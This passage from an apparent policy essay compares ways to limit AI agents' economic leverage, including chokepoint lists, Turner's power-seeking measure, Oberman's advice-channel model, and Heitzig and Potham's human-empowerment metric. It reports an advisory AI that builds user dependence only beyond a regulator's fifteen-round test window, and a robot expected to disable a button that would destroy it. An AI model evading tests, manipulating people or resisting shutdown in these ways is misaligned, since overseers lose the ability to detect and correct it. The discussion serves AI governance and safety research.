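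Harmless agents would suffer as well. A rival could buy one crucial machine from an AI-run workshop just to disrupt the workshop, which could prevent this only by declaring a higher price for the machine and paying more tax.

Posner and Weyl estimate that a tax of 5% to 10% would cut the value of privately held capital by 50% to 75%. An agent with $1 billion could then buy what used to cost $2 billion to $4 billion, so the cap would have to fall too. Hiding wealth would also become riskier for an agent, because the law would not protect property that its owner left off the register, and anyone who found it could take it or report it for a reward.

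### Separate limits on votes and sole suppliers

A simpler repair is to keep the market-value cap and add two rules. The agent may not hold more than, say, 10% of the votes in any large company, and it may not be the only supplier of anything on a list of vital inputs. The index fund meets both rules, but the ten-vote stake breaks the first because it carries 52.6% of the votes. The sole supplier breaks the second if its part is on the list.

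Existing control tests show that a rule about votes is workable, although buyers often stay just under the threshold. The list of chokepoints is the weak point. If an economy has 500 chokepoints and officials have found 490, an agent looking for leverage would search for the other ten, so a list that is 98% complete gives much less than 98% of the protection of a full one.

The systemic risk index could help officials write the list, but it identifies companies whose failure would reduce national output, so it would miss a town's only dialysis clinic, which hardly affects that output. A list of simple car chips would also have looked strange to most people before October 2025.

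An agent could also build a chokepoint instead of buying one, and officials might notice only later that its service had become vital. Companies would lobby to keep their products off the list, since being on it would mean fewer possible buyers.

The rule would punish invention if it were written too broadly, because whoever invents a product is at first its only supplier. If the list covered whole categories such as "medicines", an AI-run laboratory that discovered a drug would have to sell or license it before treating anyone. An exemption for new products would fix this, but it would also give agents an obvious way to evade the rule.

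### Can a regulator measure power itself?

The most ambitious repair drops prices. One possible replacement is Turner's average of how well an agent could do on many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) excludes from that average the reward the agent gets for being in its current state, because the agent can't control it.

For example, suppose an agent must choose one of n final outcomes, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. With one outcome available it can expect 1/2, with two it can expect 2/3, and with n it can expect n ÷ (n + 1). Each extra option adds power, but less than the one before.

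The measured difference in power depends on which goals the regulator counts. If it counts ten goals, nine of which need only money while the tenth is to halt the industries that buy the sole supplier's part, the index fund scores 9 out of 10. The sole supplier scores 10 out of 10, since its owner could instead sell the company and pursue any of the other nine goals. But if the regulator counts 999 goals that need only money, plus the goal of halting those industries, the difference shrinks to one in a thousand. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of goals affects the result, and note that with the right choice even an agent that has been shut down can have maximum power.

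Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, turned a related idea into a training method. The method rewards an agent for completing its task and penalizes it for changing how well it could do on a set of other tasks, which can be random. This made agents more careful in small grid worlds and in a more complex simulated environment. Turner says the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

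Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, criticizes any measure of power that requires averaging over goals. The paper studies an AI that can only give advice, and it measures the AI's power separately from a person's. A person's power is what they can guarantee for themselves, for each possible goal, whatever the AI says. The AI's power is how far it can move the world from the course the world would otherwise take, so the ability to destroy things counts as power.

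These definitions fit leverage well. The index fund's owner doesn't reduce what car factories can guarantee, but the sole supplier's owner reduces it a great deal, even while deliveries continue. To measure that reduction, though, the regulator needs to know how easily the factories could replace the part, which is the same elasticity that made the damage hard to estimate. Without an average over goals, some comparisons also have no answer. In Oberman's example, a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere each have an advantage the other lacks.

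Oberman also shows why checking an agent's influence once isn't enough. In the model, people follow advice more often the more they have used it, and an AI that wants their approval may try to speed this up. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy includes building dependence in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen, so a regulator who tested it for fifteen rounds would see nothing wrong.

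Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure the power that people have left. For one person it is

power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)².

Squaring the chances makes reliable choices count for more. Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, and so can give any one of four outcomes at most a 50% chance, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

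The AI then tries to keep everyone's power high, giving extra weight to those who have the least. In the 2025 version, it can't make up for taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving unlimited power to one other person who already had at least that much choice, but it can by giving enough power to two others. The designers can set a parameter that stops gains to larger groups from outweighing one person's loss, but they have to decide how large a group it should cover.

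In a small test, a simulated robot shared a grid with a person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way without being told what the person wanted. This is encouraging, but the test was far simpler than a supply chain.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention that such a measure could serve as a limit. An AI could pursue other goals as long as human power didn't fall below its starting level. They warn that there may be no plan that satisfies this. A rule that strict could stop an agent from closing an unprofitable shop if the closure left one customer with fewer choices.

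A regulator using the measure would also probably clear the sole supplier too easily. The measure estimates people's power from what the AI is expected to do, so an owner who seems likely to keep supplying appears harmless. Oberman's measure uses the worst case for the AI's messages, which is closer to what a limit on leverage needs. But a regulator who assumed the worst about every owner would forbid a lot of ordinary business.

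Protecting people's power is also different from limiting the AI's. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot would often leave a pause button working but would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would then lose its help for good. The robot might also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

Every one of these measures needs a model of how the world works and how people behave, and whoever supplies that model can influence the result. Heitzig and Potham warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. A market price can misstate the power an asset gives, but an agent usually has to spend money to change the price, while it may be able to change an assumption in its own model without spending anything.

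In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose capping the agency of the AI itself: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues its goals. Detectors trained on the model's internal activity would measure these properties, and regulators could forbid AIs above a certain level. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the idea. This cap would treat the three $1 billion holdings identically, because it ignores what the agent owns. It could still make a dangerous holding less worrying, since an agent that gives up easily is less likely to keep a factory closed until its demands are met. But it would also rule out a persistent agent whose only goal was to run a good shop, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator may not have.
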